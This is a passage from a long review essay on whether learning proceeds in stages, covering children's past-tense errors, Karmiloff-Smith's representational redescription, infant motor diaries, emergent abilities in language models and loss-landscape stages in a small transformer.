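| Why errors begin | The child starts to apply a rule | Regular verbs gain influence over shared connections | Errors begin as children start to mark tense reliably, without a rise in the share of regular verbs |
| Verbs that parents use often | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Similar-sounding irregular verbs | Protect a verb from errors | Protect a verb from errors | They do protect it |
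| Similar-sounding regular verbs | No effect | Attract errors | No effect found |

The second and third rows don't help decide between the theories. Marcus and colleagues concede that the memory for irregular verbs may work like a connectionist network, and they use this to explain why "sang" helps protect "rang". The last row favours the rule, because a rule that applies to every verb shouldn't depend on what the verb sounds like. But the evidence there is a failure to find an effect, in data where many verbs occur only a few times for each child.

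The first row also favours the rule, though it makes the U less dramatic. Before children mark tense reliably, they often say things like "Yesterday I go". Suppose a child needs the past tense of "go" 100 times and says "went" 80 times and "go" 20 times. The error rate that Marcus and colleagues use leaves out the plain verb, so she counts as 100 per cent correct. A year later she says "went" 95 times and "goed" 5 times, so her score falls to 95 per cent even though her memory for "went" has improved. The psychologist Joseph Stemberger counts the plain verb as an error, so on his measure her score rises from 80 to 95 per cent and there is no U.

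Marcus and colleagues left the plain verb out for a good reason. They wanted to separate whether a child marks the past tense from how she marks it. But if they are right about the blocked rule, the dip need not involve a loss of knowledge. The child has acquired a way to fill gaps in her memory, and it sometimes produces the wrong form.

### Newer networks and the same question

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, but they said the 1986 network's main ideas had spread through the study of language. By then the network itself was badly out of date. Its groups of three sounds couldn't distinguish some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" ("straight") and "algalgal" ("ramrod straight") consist of the same groups.

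Kirov and Cotterell revived the debate in 2018 with the kind of network that engineers were using for translation. One part reads the verb one sound at a time, and another uses what the first has read to produce the past tense one sound at a time. This handles words of any length without the old groups of three. They concluded that such networks learn the full set of correct patterns and often make human-like errors, which answers many of the criticisms from 1988. They chose not to address whether the network uses rules, and said they couldn't tell whether it has separate paths for regular and irregular verbs. The network's success doesn't refute the theory of a rule plus a memory, because the network might have learned something similar.

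*A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) summarises a 2019 re-test of this network by Maria Corkery and her colleagues. Copies with different random starting parameters varied widely in how well they matched people's responses, so a good match from one copy could be partly luck. The copies typically did no better than an older rule-based model. Some linguists also doubt that frequency can explain the errors. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that children overregularize a productive pattern however common or rare it is. Children also rarely make the opposite mistake, such as "pang" for "pinged", so a good model has to match how often they make each kind of error.

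Large language models seem ideal for studying the U-shape, because researchers can test the same network at many checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues tested checkpoints from several families of openly released models, including Pythia and OLMo, in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026). They gave each checkpoint the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect ending, such as "I love books" and "I love book". They divide Pythia's learning into three phases. Little changes until some point before 100 million tokens of training. The probability of the correct forms then rises until somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and levels off. By the end, the models gave the correct forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect ones.

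The 32 pairs do not test for overregularization, because none of them contrasts an irregular form with its regularized version, such as "went" with "goed". The closest pairs, such as "mice" and "mouse" or "written" and "wrote", contain two real words, one of which doesn't fit the sentence. A model could therefore pass all of these tests during a period when it produces forms like "goed", or fail them without ever regularizing a verb.

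Shirin Abkenar and colleagues use the term "U-shaped learning" for a comparison between models of different sizes. On the sentence "Smiles indicate happiness", Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters did better than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the 12-billion-parameter model did well again. These are separate networks, so the pattern doesn't show that any of them learned something and then lost it. The team could also have missed a brief dip, because it tested Pythia at steps 3,000 and 13,000 with nothing in between, a gap of roughly 20 billion tokens. A direct test would track the probabilities of "went" and "goed" in the same sentence across closely spaced checkpoints, one verb at a time.

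### Stages, strategies and the shape of the curve

A U-shaped curve is not by itself evidence of either a stage or competing strategies. A new rule can produce one, but so can a sudden change in training, a network trained on a fixed set of examples, or a measure that leaves out errors such as "Yesterday I go". Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave another explanation, in which children reorganise the knowledge behind a skill they have already mastered.

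Children's use of both forms fits the overlapping-waves model better than a strict stage theory. The blocked rule also resembles Siegler's simulation of addition, in which a child who can't retrieve an answer counts instead. But errors like "goed" don't form much of a wave, since they usually stay at a few per cent for years and then fade, without becoming the main form for most verbs.

The evidence for a fixed order, in which correct forms come before errors, is strong for only two of the five children tested. The onset of errors might mark a difference in kind if children do acquire a rule, but the graded account is still a serious alternative. Coherence across tasks looks weak. Verbs follow different courses, and in the recordings Adam first regularized a noun ten months after he first regularized a verb, though irregular plurals are so rare that he may have had few chances to get one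 wrong. Children produce both correct forms and errors for years. How often parents use a verb is an independent cause that helps explain which verbs children get wrong, but it doesn't explain when the errors begin. The best predictor of that is reliable use of the past tense, which is part of the behaviour being explained and so isn't an independent cause.

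## Balancing blocks, impossible drawings and representational redescription

Karmiloff-Smith, who trained with Piaget's group in Geneva, saw errors like "goed", made after months of saying "went", as a sign that a child was reorganising what she knew. Her best-known example comes from her 1974 block-balancing study with Inhelder, *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*.

### Blocks that balance off-centre

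*Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 9 tried to balance blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks were symmetrical and balanced in the middle. Others were visibly heavier at one end, and a third kind looked symmetrical but balanced off-centre because of lead hidden inside. The youngest children balanced all the blocks by sliding each one back and forth and feeling which way it tipped. Slightly older children balanced only the first kind. They placed every block at its geometric centre, and if it fell, they put it aside as impossible to balance. The oldest children balanced all the blocks by trying the centre first and then adjusting by feel.

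The children in the middle group still had the skill. When they closed their eyes, they went back to balancing the blocks by feel. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that they had formed a theory that things balance in the middle, and trusted it more than the evidence from the blocks.

A comparison of different age groups can't show that any one child got worse, although Karmiloff-Smith reported sometimes seeing the same sequence while a child worked on a single task. Bonawitz and her colleagues later grouped children by their beliefs about balance. Those with no theory were about 5 on average, those who thought blocks balance at their centre were nearly 7, and those who took weight into account were about 7½. Children with different theories also explored a block differently after seeing the same evidence, so the theories seem to be real. But the average ages don't show that children were good at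 balancing before they had a theory.

### A man that does not exist

Dips like this are rare, so Karmiloff-Smith also looked for signs of reorganisation in a skill without an obvious dip. For *Constraints on representational change* (1990), she asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist. They did the same for a man and an animal.

Almost all the children managed to change something. Those aged 4 to 6 changed the shape or size of a part, changed the overall outline, or left a part out. For example, *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* mentions a house with oval windows and a house with no windows or door. Children aged 8 to 10 also moved parts around, gave a man extra arms or legs, and combined different kinds of things, for example by drawing a man with a horse's legs.

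Karmiloff-Smith thought that a young child draws a man by running through a fixed routine. The child can leave off the last part by stopping early, but can't interrupt the routine to put in something new. To check that the younger children weren't just short of ideas, she asked eight 5-year-olds to draw a man with two heads. Seven couldn't do it, though they could slowly copy a picture of one. They could draw a house with wings, which a child can add after finishing the house.

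### Four levels of knowledge

Karmiloff-Smith called her explanation representational redescription. In her account, children repeatedly recode the knowledge behind a skill in forms they can use more flexibly. *From meta-processes to conscious access* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1986) sets out four levels, one implicit and three explicit. The examples here apply them to the blocks.

| Level | What the child can do with the knowledge | Example |
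|---|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | Run a procedure from start to finish, but not use its parts separately | She slides each block until it feels steady |
| Explicit 1 (E1) | Connect what several procedures have in common, without being aware of it | She treats every block as something that balances in the middle |
| Explicit 2 (E2) | Think about it consciously, in its original form, such as an image or a movement | She pictures where a block will balance |
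| Explicit 3 (E3) | Link it to the same knowledge in other forms, and often put it into words | She explains why a heavy end moves the balance point |

Redescription copies a procedure and leaves the original in place. The copy loses some detail but is easier to work with, much as a street map leaves out the houses and makes it easier to plan a route. The middle group could still balance blocks with their eyes shut because they still had the original procedure.

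### Three phases that recur

The levels describe forms of knowledge. Karmiloff-Smith also described three phases in how a child's behaviour changes. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, illustrates these phases with Karmiloff-Smith's French example, in which "un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief".

1. In the first phase, the child learns from outside. She compares what she says with what adults say until she uses "un mouchoir" correctly for both meanings. But she has stored the two uses separately, and nothing in her memory links them.
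2. In the second phase, she works on her own knowledge and pays less attention to what adults say. She redescribes the two uses at level E1, which lets her connect them. She may now say "un de mouchoir" when she means exactly one, which is wrong in French but keeps the two meanings apart.
3. In the third phase, she takes account of adult speech again and drops the extra word. She sounds just as she did in the first phase, but the two uses are now linked in her memory.

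Levels E2 and E3 come only after this cycle is complete. The second phase doesn't always produce mistakes, and in most skills the child would go on performing correctly throughout.

On this account, failure helps a child build a procedure, and success sets off the second phase. Once the procedure works reliably, she gets only positive feedback, and this stability allows her to start reorganising. Karmiloff-Smith argued that failure couldn't be the whole explanation because children change forms that they already use correctly and that other people already understand. Siegler and Jenkins's study of addition gives her some support, since most of the children invented a quicker method on sums that were easy for them. But errors after success don't have to come from a process that detects success. Neural networks, which have no such process, can also get worse for a while when they learn exceptions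 to a regular pattern.

### Phases, stages and strategies

A phase in this theory is much narrower than one of Piaget's stages because it applies to one piece of knowledge, such as how to use a French article or balance a block. A child can be in the first phase for one and the third for another. The phases come in a fixed order but at no set ages, and the cycle starts again with each new thing the child learns. In her 1994 *Précis of Beyond modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith argued against Piaget that development rarely involves stage-like change across domains. She also gave conflict a smaller role than many stage theories do. In those theories, conflict between ideas starts the reorganisation, but she thought that children notice conflicts within their knowledge only once it is stable.

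Because old procedures survive, Karmiloff-Smith's theory allows several ways of solving a problem to coexist, as Siegler's does. The theories differ on how children choose among them. In the overlapping-waves model, children tend to use each strategy where it works best. A child who could balance a block by feel but calls it impossible is choosing badly, and Karmiloff-Smith's theory explains why. It also predicts that children will be less open to outside influence at some periods than at others. *The development of context sensitivity in children's graphic copying strategies* proposes testing this by first having children copy a pattern divided in a particular way. If Siegler is right, this should affect how children of every age then copy the whole pattern, but Karmiloff-Smith's theory implies that the effect should vary with age.

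### Young children who could draw two heads

Spensley thought the 1990 drawings were weak evidence for a fixed routine, partly because Karmiloff-Smith had not systematically recorded the order in which children drew the parts. A child who can change the shape of a head must already have some access to the head as a separate part. If children could add wings to a finished house, they could also have added a second head to a finished man.

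In Spensley's first experiment, 28 children aged 4 to 9 drew two ordinary men, a man with a beard and a man that does not exist. When a child was halfway through one of the ordinary men, Spensley knocked a jar of pens onto the floor and asked the child to help pick them up. All the children she interrupted then carried on where they had left off. All but two of the 28 drew the beard along with the rest of the face. Of the 16 children aged 4 to 6, 12 changed something about the man that does not exist, and 11 of those made the change partway through the drawing. Only three of the 28 children drew the parts common to all four men in the same order every time.

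The age difference reappeared, since only the older children added extra parts when drawing a man that does not exist. But when Spensley asked 15 other children aged 4 to 6 for specific changes, such as two heads, legs coming out of the arms or wings instead of arms, 14 managed every kind. In another experiment, ten 5-year-olds took an average of 99.7 seconds to copy a man with two heads and 98.9 seconds to copy a man with a hat and bow tie. Copying is slow in general, so the laborious copying in 1990 was not good evidence that two heads are especially hard to draw.

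The younger children in the 1990 study probably did not understand the request or did not think of the more unusual changes. Later research mostly supports Spensley. Picard and Vinter (2005) review the drawing studies in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*. They report that children make more changes as they get older, but that the instructions matter and the order of drawing is less rigid than Karmiloff-Smith supposed, though studies disagree about the order.

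According to Spensley, Karmiloff-Smith accepted these points and came to see drawing as an awkward test, because a child can see from the half-finished picture where to continue. She still believed that early knowledge in other areas is tied to a fixed sequence. Her reply explains why children could carry on after an interruption, but not why the same child drew the parts in a different order from one picture to the next.

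### Levels inferred from behaviour

A more general objection, close to Brainerd's complaint about Piaget's stages, is that researchers infer the levels from the behaviour the levels are supposed to explain. If a child answers correctly in the first and third phases, and often in the second, researchers can't tell from her answers which phase she is in. Spensley argued that the only evidence for the three phases was U-shaped curves, and other psychologists, including David Klahr, dismissed those curves as products of how researchers measured performance.

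Karmiloff-Smith can reply that she also used other signs of reorganisation. She looked for children who correct a phrase that was already grammatical and clear, because a failure to communicate can't explain such a correction. Asking a child to balance a block with her eyes closed is a better test, because it shows that she has a procedure she isn't using. But neither sign shows that earlier success caused the reorganisation. To test that, researchers would need to define success in advance and see whether reorganisation follows. This is possible with blocks, which either balance or fall. In drawing, a three-year-old's head on two legs is already recognisable as a person, while many five-year-olds leave out the neck, so it isn't clear when the second phase should begin.

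Karen Pine and David Messer also had children balance beams, and recorded what the children said as well as what they did. Some children who insisted on balancing beams at the centre could say that things balance in the middle, although according to the theory a child at level E1 cannot yet put this into words. Pine and Messer kept the theory but added intermediate levels. The revised theory fits what children say and do better, but each new level makes it harder to refute.

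The same behaviour can also have a simpler explanation. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, imagines a girl called Paloma who has had a concept of a leg since before she could draw one. As she gets older, she learns to use this concept to find the leg-drawing part of her routine, and can then leave out a leg or swap it with an arm. She has become better at using knowledge she already had, without redescribing any of it. Abrahamsen thinks the data don't show which account is right.

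She also noticed that the phases may be less independent than Karmiloff-Smith claimed. In several domains, children showed implicit knowledge at 3 or 4, level E1 at about 5 and the later levels at 6 or 7. If each skill had its own timetable, the ages should vary more, so some general ability may be developing as well. But the tasks may just have been similarly difficult.

### What ordinary networks lack

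In 1987 McClelland presented his balance scale network at a conference in Oxford. Afterwards Karmiloff-Smith told him that he had perhaps explained how children acquire implicit knowledge, but not how they redescribe it, which mattered more to her. She and the philosopher Andy Clark developed this criticism in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993).

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that a connectionist network is a good model of level I. Because its knowledge is spread across its connections, it can't take out one part and use it for something else. *Learning and Labeling* (Dennett, 1993) quotes a description of this as "knowledge in the system" but not yet "knowledge to the system". A person who knows how to win at noughts and crosses can deliberately lose to a small child, but an ordinary network trained only to win would need more training before it could lose on purpose. They held that such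 a network stops learning at the point where redescription begins in a child.

They suggested that a system could keep the trained network, copy it, and remove the least important units from the copy. The copy would then be simpler and perhaps easier to use elsewhere. Abrahamsen doubted that this would be enough. A simple network blends the steps of a procedure together, and removing units might not separate the steps. To adapt the copy to a new task, the system might also have to put back units it had just removed.

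Dennett, also a philosopher, asked whether redescription depends on language. A child who hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words near the stove before she understands them. Dennett suggested that she comes to be able to think about such half-understood labels separately from what she is doing. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought instead that people can use language as they do because they can already redescribe what they know. Dennett admitted that his account was speculative, and it doesn't rule out some inborn tendency to label things.

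In 2020 Andrew Lampinen and McClelland built a system that comes closer to the winning-and-losing example. In McClelland's account, one network plays games, and a pattern of activity in the system sets that network's connection strengths. The pattern therefore describes what the network knows, and another network can change it. After learning to turn winning strategies into losing ones for some games, the system could do the same for other games.

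This shows that a neural network can work on a description of its own knowledge, so the limit Clark and Karmiloff-Smith identified applies to ordinary network designs, not to neural networks in general. However, Lampinen set the system up to form and change the description. Karmiloff-Smith thought children do this by themselves, and McClelland wrote in 2021 that no existing design had captured that ability.

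### Redescription and the stage criteria

Karmiloff-Smith's theory claims a difference in kind most clearly, because it holds that a child's knowledge can be reorganised even when her answers stay the same. The best evidence is the child who can balance a block only with her eyes shut. Karmiloff-Smith meant the drawing studies to show that early knowledge is rigid, but they mostly count against that idea. The block study fits the fixed order that the theory requires, but comparing age groups can't establish that individual children follow it.

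The theory does not predict coherence across tasks, though the similar ages that Abrahamsen noticed suggest there may be some. The block and drawing studies provide little evidence about how abrupt the changes are or how long children spend between phases. Stable success could count as an independent cause if researchers measured it before the reorganisation began, but nobody has yet shown that it triggers the reorganisation.

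## Infant motor skills and the effect of sampling on apparent stages

To find out how long a child spends between phases, researchers have to observe the same child repeatedly, but they rarely know in advance how often they need to. If they observe too rarely, they may see a stage that isn't there. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, measured this problem in infants' motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing. Parents can check these every day, although the skills are not ways of thinking.

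### Eleven infants and 32 skills

Parents in 11 families kept a daily checklist of 32 skills, starting before their infant could do any of them. Each skill had a definition. Standing, for instance, meant balancing for at least three seconds without holding on to anything. Parents ticked a skill if they saw it at any time that day. Eight of the infants had parents who were professors or doctoral students, and one was the daughter of Karen Adolph, the psychologist who led the study. A twelfth family gave up after three months because the work was too gruelling.

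This produced 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one infant. In 41 of them (16 per cent), the skill appeared from one day to the next and did not disappear again. In the rest, it switched between present and absent 3 to 72 times, with an average of about 13. For example, one infant stood every day after first standing, while another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

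Adolph and colleagues then deleted entries to imitate a researcher who visits less often. To simulate weekly visits, they kept every seventh day's entry and assumed that nothing changed until the next visit. They repeated this for every possible starting day.

| | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes in a record | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Share of the variable records that look like a single step | 0% | 51% | 91% |
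| Average error in the age at which the skill became reliable | – | 6 days | 15 days |

With monthly visits, 93 per cent of all the records looked like steps. If an infant stands on some days but not on others for three weeks before she stands reliably, at most one monthly visit can fall within that period. Whether or not she stands at that visit, her record will show a single change from absent to present. Similarly, a psychologist who tested conservation every six months would record a single step for a child who had wavered for five months.

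Researchers who visit monthly also tend to date the change too late, and an error of two weeks could reverse the apparent order of two skills that emerge close together.

### Whether the daily changes are real

A parent who overlooks a skill for one day adds two false changes to the record. Adolph and colleagues thought parents were more likely to make the opposite mistake, ticking a skill because they had seen it the day before, which would hide changes. In a separate study of 95 parents, experimenters who had not seen the diaries visited homes, and their observations agreed with the parents' on 11 of 12 measures. Some entries are probably wrong, but parents would have to make many mistakes to produce an average of 13 changes.

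Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants practise new skills at the limit of their ability. An infant's best stand might last two seconds on Monday, four on Tuesday and two and a half on Wednesday. If parents count only stands of at least three seconds, they will record no, yes, no in the diary, although her balance has barely changed. Such a record therefore doesn't show that she is switching between two states. If parents had timed each stand, they might have found steady improvement with ordinary day-to-day variation.

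Frequent observation can also make a mastered skill look unstable. If a child performs a mastered skill on 95 per cent of days, she will miss about five days in 100, which adds about ten changes to her record. Adolph and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the period of learning with a later, stable period. They still advise observing as often as possible, because researchers can thin or smooth a dense record but can't recover observations missing from a sparse one.

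Sparse observation has the opposite effect with a continuous quantity such as height. Adolph and colleagues describe research in which infants grew by as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day and then not at all for days or weeks. Yearly measurements hide these spurts and produce the smooth curves of a growth chart.

### Sudden changes hidden in an average

Averaging can hide a jump even when the records are complete, as with the children who each gave up finger counting overnight. In *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach*, Hofman, Jansen and colleagues (2018) simulated 30 children who each jump from a score of about 0.5 to about 2.5, at an average age of 6 with a standard deviation of half a year. About 16 per cent should have jumped by 5½, half by 6, and 84 per cent by 6½. If we ignore a slight upward slope in the scores, the expected averages at those ages are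 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2. The average seems to grow steadily even though hardly any child ever scores 1.5.

To study real individuals, Hofman and his colleagues, including Jansen and van der Maas from the balance scale research, used data from Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic, often daily. The site rates children much as chess federations rate players, treating each problem as an opponent, and gives them harder problems as their ratings rise.

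Over 15 weeks of multiplication problems, one child mastered 23 × 2 from one attempt to the next, mastered 7 × 10 slowly, and kept alternating between right and wrong answers to 2 × 1. However, the website avoids repeating recent problems, so the child could have learned 23 × 2 gradually between attempts.

Hofman and colleagues also analysed about 3.1 million answers from frequent users, treating each child's answers to each problem as a series. The chance of a correct answer changed detectably in only 19 per cent of the addition series and 36 per cent of the multiplication series. Most changes were improvements, but 30 per cent in addition and 14 per cent in multiplication were declines. In 20 per cent of the addition series and 15 per cent of the multiplication series, a wrong answer followed every correct one.

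Some of these relapses are probably luck. The website chose problems that these children had about a 60 per cent chance of solving. The analysis was meant to include series of at least five answers. If the chance of success stayed at 60 per cent, about 23 per cent of five-answer series would show a wrong answer after every correct one. The website also withholds problems that are still too hard and drops those that have become easy, so the data often miss the beginning and end of learning.

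Progress was also fairly specific to the type of problem. Children who improved quickly on some problems from the multiplication tables tended to improve quickly on others, with an average correlation of 0.47. But their rate of improvement on those problems was unrelated to their rate on problems with 10, 100 or 1,000.

### Scores that turn steady progress into a jump

All-or-nothing scoring made the model with five-digit answers seem to improve suddenly, and it distorts progress more when a problem has more steps. If a long multiplication takes ten independent steps and a child gets each one right with probability *p*, she solves it with probability *p*¹⁰.

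| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When *p* rises from 80 to 95 per cent, she gets only one and a half more steps right on average, but her score rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Her earlier progress hardly shows in her score, because at 50 per cent per step she would solve about one problem in a thousand and would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems.

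The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper compared separate networks of different sizes, which is more like comparing children of different ages than following one child.

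A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring usually caused the jump. If a model's loss on each token is *l*, its probability of getting one token right is e^(−*l*), and its probability of getting *L* tokens right is roughly e^(−*Ll*), assuming that errors are independent. For a ten-token answer, a fall in the loss from 0.22 to 0.05 raises accuracy from 11 to about 60 per cent, as in the table.

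Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when answers had to be exactly right, but performance improved smoothly with model size when the score depended on how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the exact-answer score. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92 per cent of these appeared under one of two scores, one that required an exact answer and one that gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as most likely.

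This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but weaker evidence that the underlying change is always smooth. Only four GPT-3 models were available, and the largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest had 6.7 billion. Measurements that far apart can miss a jump in between.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a case closer to the ten-step problem. Nineteen language models attempted multi-step puzzles. Scores were near zero for models trained with less computation and rose sharply for those trained with more. The researchers could use the weaker models' results to predict how well the strongest would do on every intermediate step, but not on the final step, even though in some puzzles this was a simple division. They suggest that errors from the earlier steps had accumulated.

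### Jumps that remain on a continuous measure

According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues compared models by their loss during training instead of their size. They found that some abilities appeared once the loss fell to a certain point, and that this tipping point remained when they used continuous scores.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that combines a real jump with gradual change. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose fairly gradually, but the most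 common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained one network of each size could easily have found a jump at the wrong size, or no jump at all.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on the loss. In a related experiment with pretrained language models, the continuous score revealed groups that did not appear in the accuracy scores. These results resemble the two-peaked score distributions that van der Maas and Molenaar looked for in children, but the networks had all finished training, so the low scorers were not necessarily becoming high scorers.

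*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) gives better evidence of a jump within a single network. The network learned to fill in missing numbers in a grid. At first it copied the given numbers and put zero in the gaps. At about step 15,000, its squared error suddenly fell, and it then solved the task well. Squared error has no pass/fail threshold, so the scoring can't have created this drop.

A smooth curve can also hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that overall loss averages over many skills that a model learns suddenly at different times, much as a class average combines many children. They divided the loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters were moving. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, they could separate the digit positions by grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves.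 When they also used the directions, they could pick out the skill of carrying.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date each breakthrough to the moment the loss accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a moment, so finding one doesn't prove the change was abrupt. The match between the groups and a recognisable skill is more convincing.

By 2025 the dispute had narrowed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously". Of the stage criteria, this usage requires a difference in kind but not abruptness.

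### Checkpoints and time axes

Researchers choose when to save checkpoints of a neural network, so they can make the same mistake as a psychologist who visits an infant monthly. They often save more checkpoints early in training, when networks tend to change fastest. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a language model seemed to improve at using several lengths of context all at once. The researchers warn that the improvements may only have looked simultaneous, because they happened late in training, when checkpoints were further apart. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) avoided wide gaps by using checkpoints from every 100 steps of a 150,000-step run, plus several hundred more at logarithmic intervals.

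The scale of a graph's time axis can also affect how abrupt a change looks. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same width. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 100,000, the second half of training takes up only about 6 per cent of it, so a change spread over those 50,000 steps can look sudden. On a linear axis covering the same range, a change between steps 100 and 1,000 takes up less than 1 per cent of the width and looks like a jump at the start.

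*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) therefore looked for a transition on a linear axis. It reports one in the words that a very small model produced, though a single model is weak evidence. Grouping checkpoints can create or hide jumps too. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) grouped checkpoints of the Pythia language models in several ways and found no jump in its measure with any grouping.

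### Checks for a claim of abruptness

A claim that a child or network changed abruptly should pass these checks:

- Several observations fall within or close to the change, and adding more doesn't break it into smaller steps.
- The jump appears in individual children or training runs, and not only in a group's average or most common score.
- It remains when researchers use a continuous score and enough test problems to detect low success rates.
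- It is larger than the ordinary ups and downs before and after it.
- In a network, it doesn't depend on a logarithmic or linear time axis, or on one way of grouping checkpoints.
- No sudden change in teaching or training data happened at the same time.

A claim that a change was gradual needs similar support, because a smooth curve may come from sparse measurements or from averaging over people, problems or skills.

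### Motor skills and the stage criteria

The infant diaries are evidence that most motor skills don't appear abruptly, and they show that mixed states are common. Parents recorded only yes or no, and in every infant at least 65 per cent of the records switched back and forth between the two. With only two possible answers, the diaries can't show whether an infant was moving between two distinct states or slowly getting stronger.

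The diaries are less useful for the other criteria. Some of the skills have a fixed order by definition, since an infant can't walk three metres without first walking two, so their order is one of Brainerd's measurement sequences. The diaries also don't identify a cause. The arithmetic data count against coherence across tasks, because even within multiplication, fast progress on one kind of problem was not associated with fast progress on another.

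## A small transformer divided into stages by its loss landscape

When researchers look for stages in a network's behaviour, the stages they find may depend on the tests they choose, just as the recorded age at which an infant begins to stand depends on what counts as standing. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by setting the stage boundaries before looking for changes in what the network did and how it worked. They used one measure of the geometry of the loss landscape around the network's parameters, and started a new stage wherever that measure levelled off.

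Their main network was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, so gaps between observations are less of a worry than in most studies of children. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a mathematical task.

### How the LLC measures freedom

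You can picture a network's loss as a landscape in which each setting of the parameters is a place and the loss is its height. Training moves the network downhill. The bottom of a valley may be a single point, or it may include a level path along which the parameters can change without raising the loss. Mathematicians call a minimum with such a path degenerate. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a minimum is, and a lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum.

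The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. To define it, take all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and consider the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The exact formula also has a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε and changes much more slowly.)

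Suppose there are two parameters and the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂². If ε is 0.01, the low-loss settings fill a circle with a radius of 0.1. If ε is 0.0001, the radius is 0.01 and the area is 100 times smaller. The area shrinks by the same factor as ε, so the LLC is 1. If *w*₂ doesn't affect the loss, the low-loss settings form a strip instead, and its width shrinks only tenfold.

| Loss near the minimum | How much the area shrinks when ε falls 100-fold | LLC |
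|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 100 times | 1 |
| *w*₁², with *w*₂ unused | 10 times | ½ |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | 10 times | ½ |
| *w*₁⁴, with *w*₂ unused | 3.2 times | ¼ |

Making a valley five times steeper doesn't change its LLC, because the area still shrinks at the same rate. The LLC is closer to a count of the parameters the network effectively uses, with each ordinary one adding ½ and each unused one adding nothing, so Hoogland and colleagues also treat it as a measure of the network's complexity. If all 3.36 million parameters of the language model mattered independently, its LLC would be about 1.68 million, but the estimates are on the order of 100.

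### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in 3 million dimensions directly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling. A program starts at a checkpoint and takes a random walk through nearby parameter settings. At each step it moves slightly downhill, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint. It then calculates:

estimated LLC = constant × (average loss on the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

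The constant was 21.7 for the language model, so an average loss 2 higher than the checkpoint's would give an estimate of 43.4. The estimate is low if the program can move a long way without raising the loss. The program took 20 walks of 200 steps for each checkpoint. Computing the whole curve took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours to train the model.

The main weakness is that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The walk may then reach points with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint prevents this but also limits how much of the landscape the walk explores. Large steps can also make the estimate diverge, and small ones can stop it from settling.

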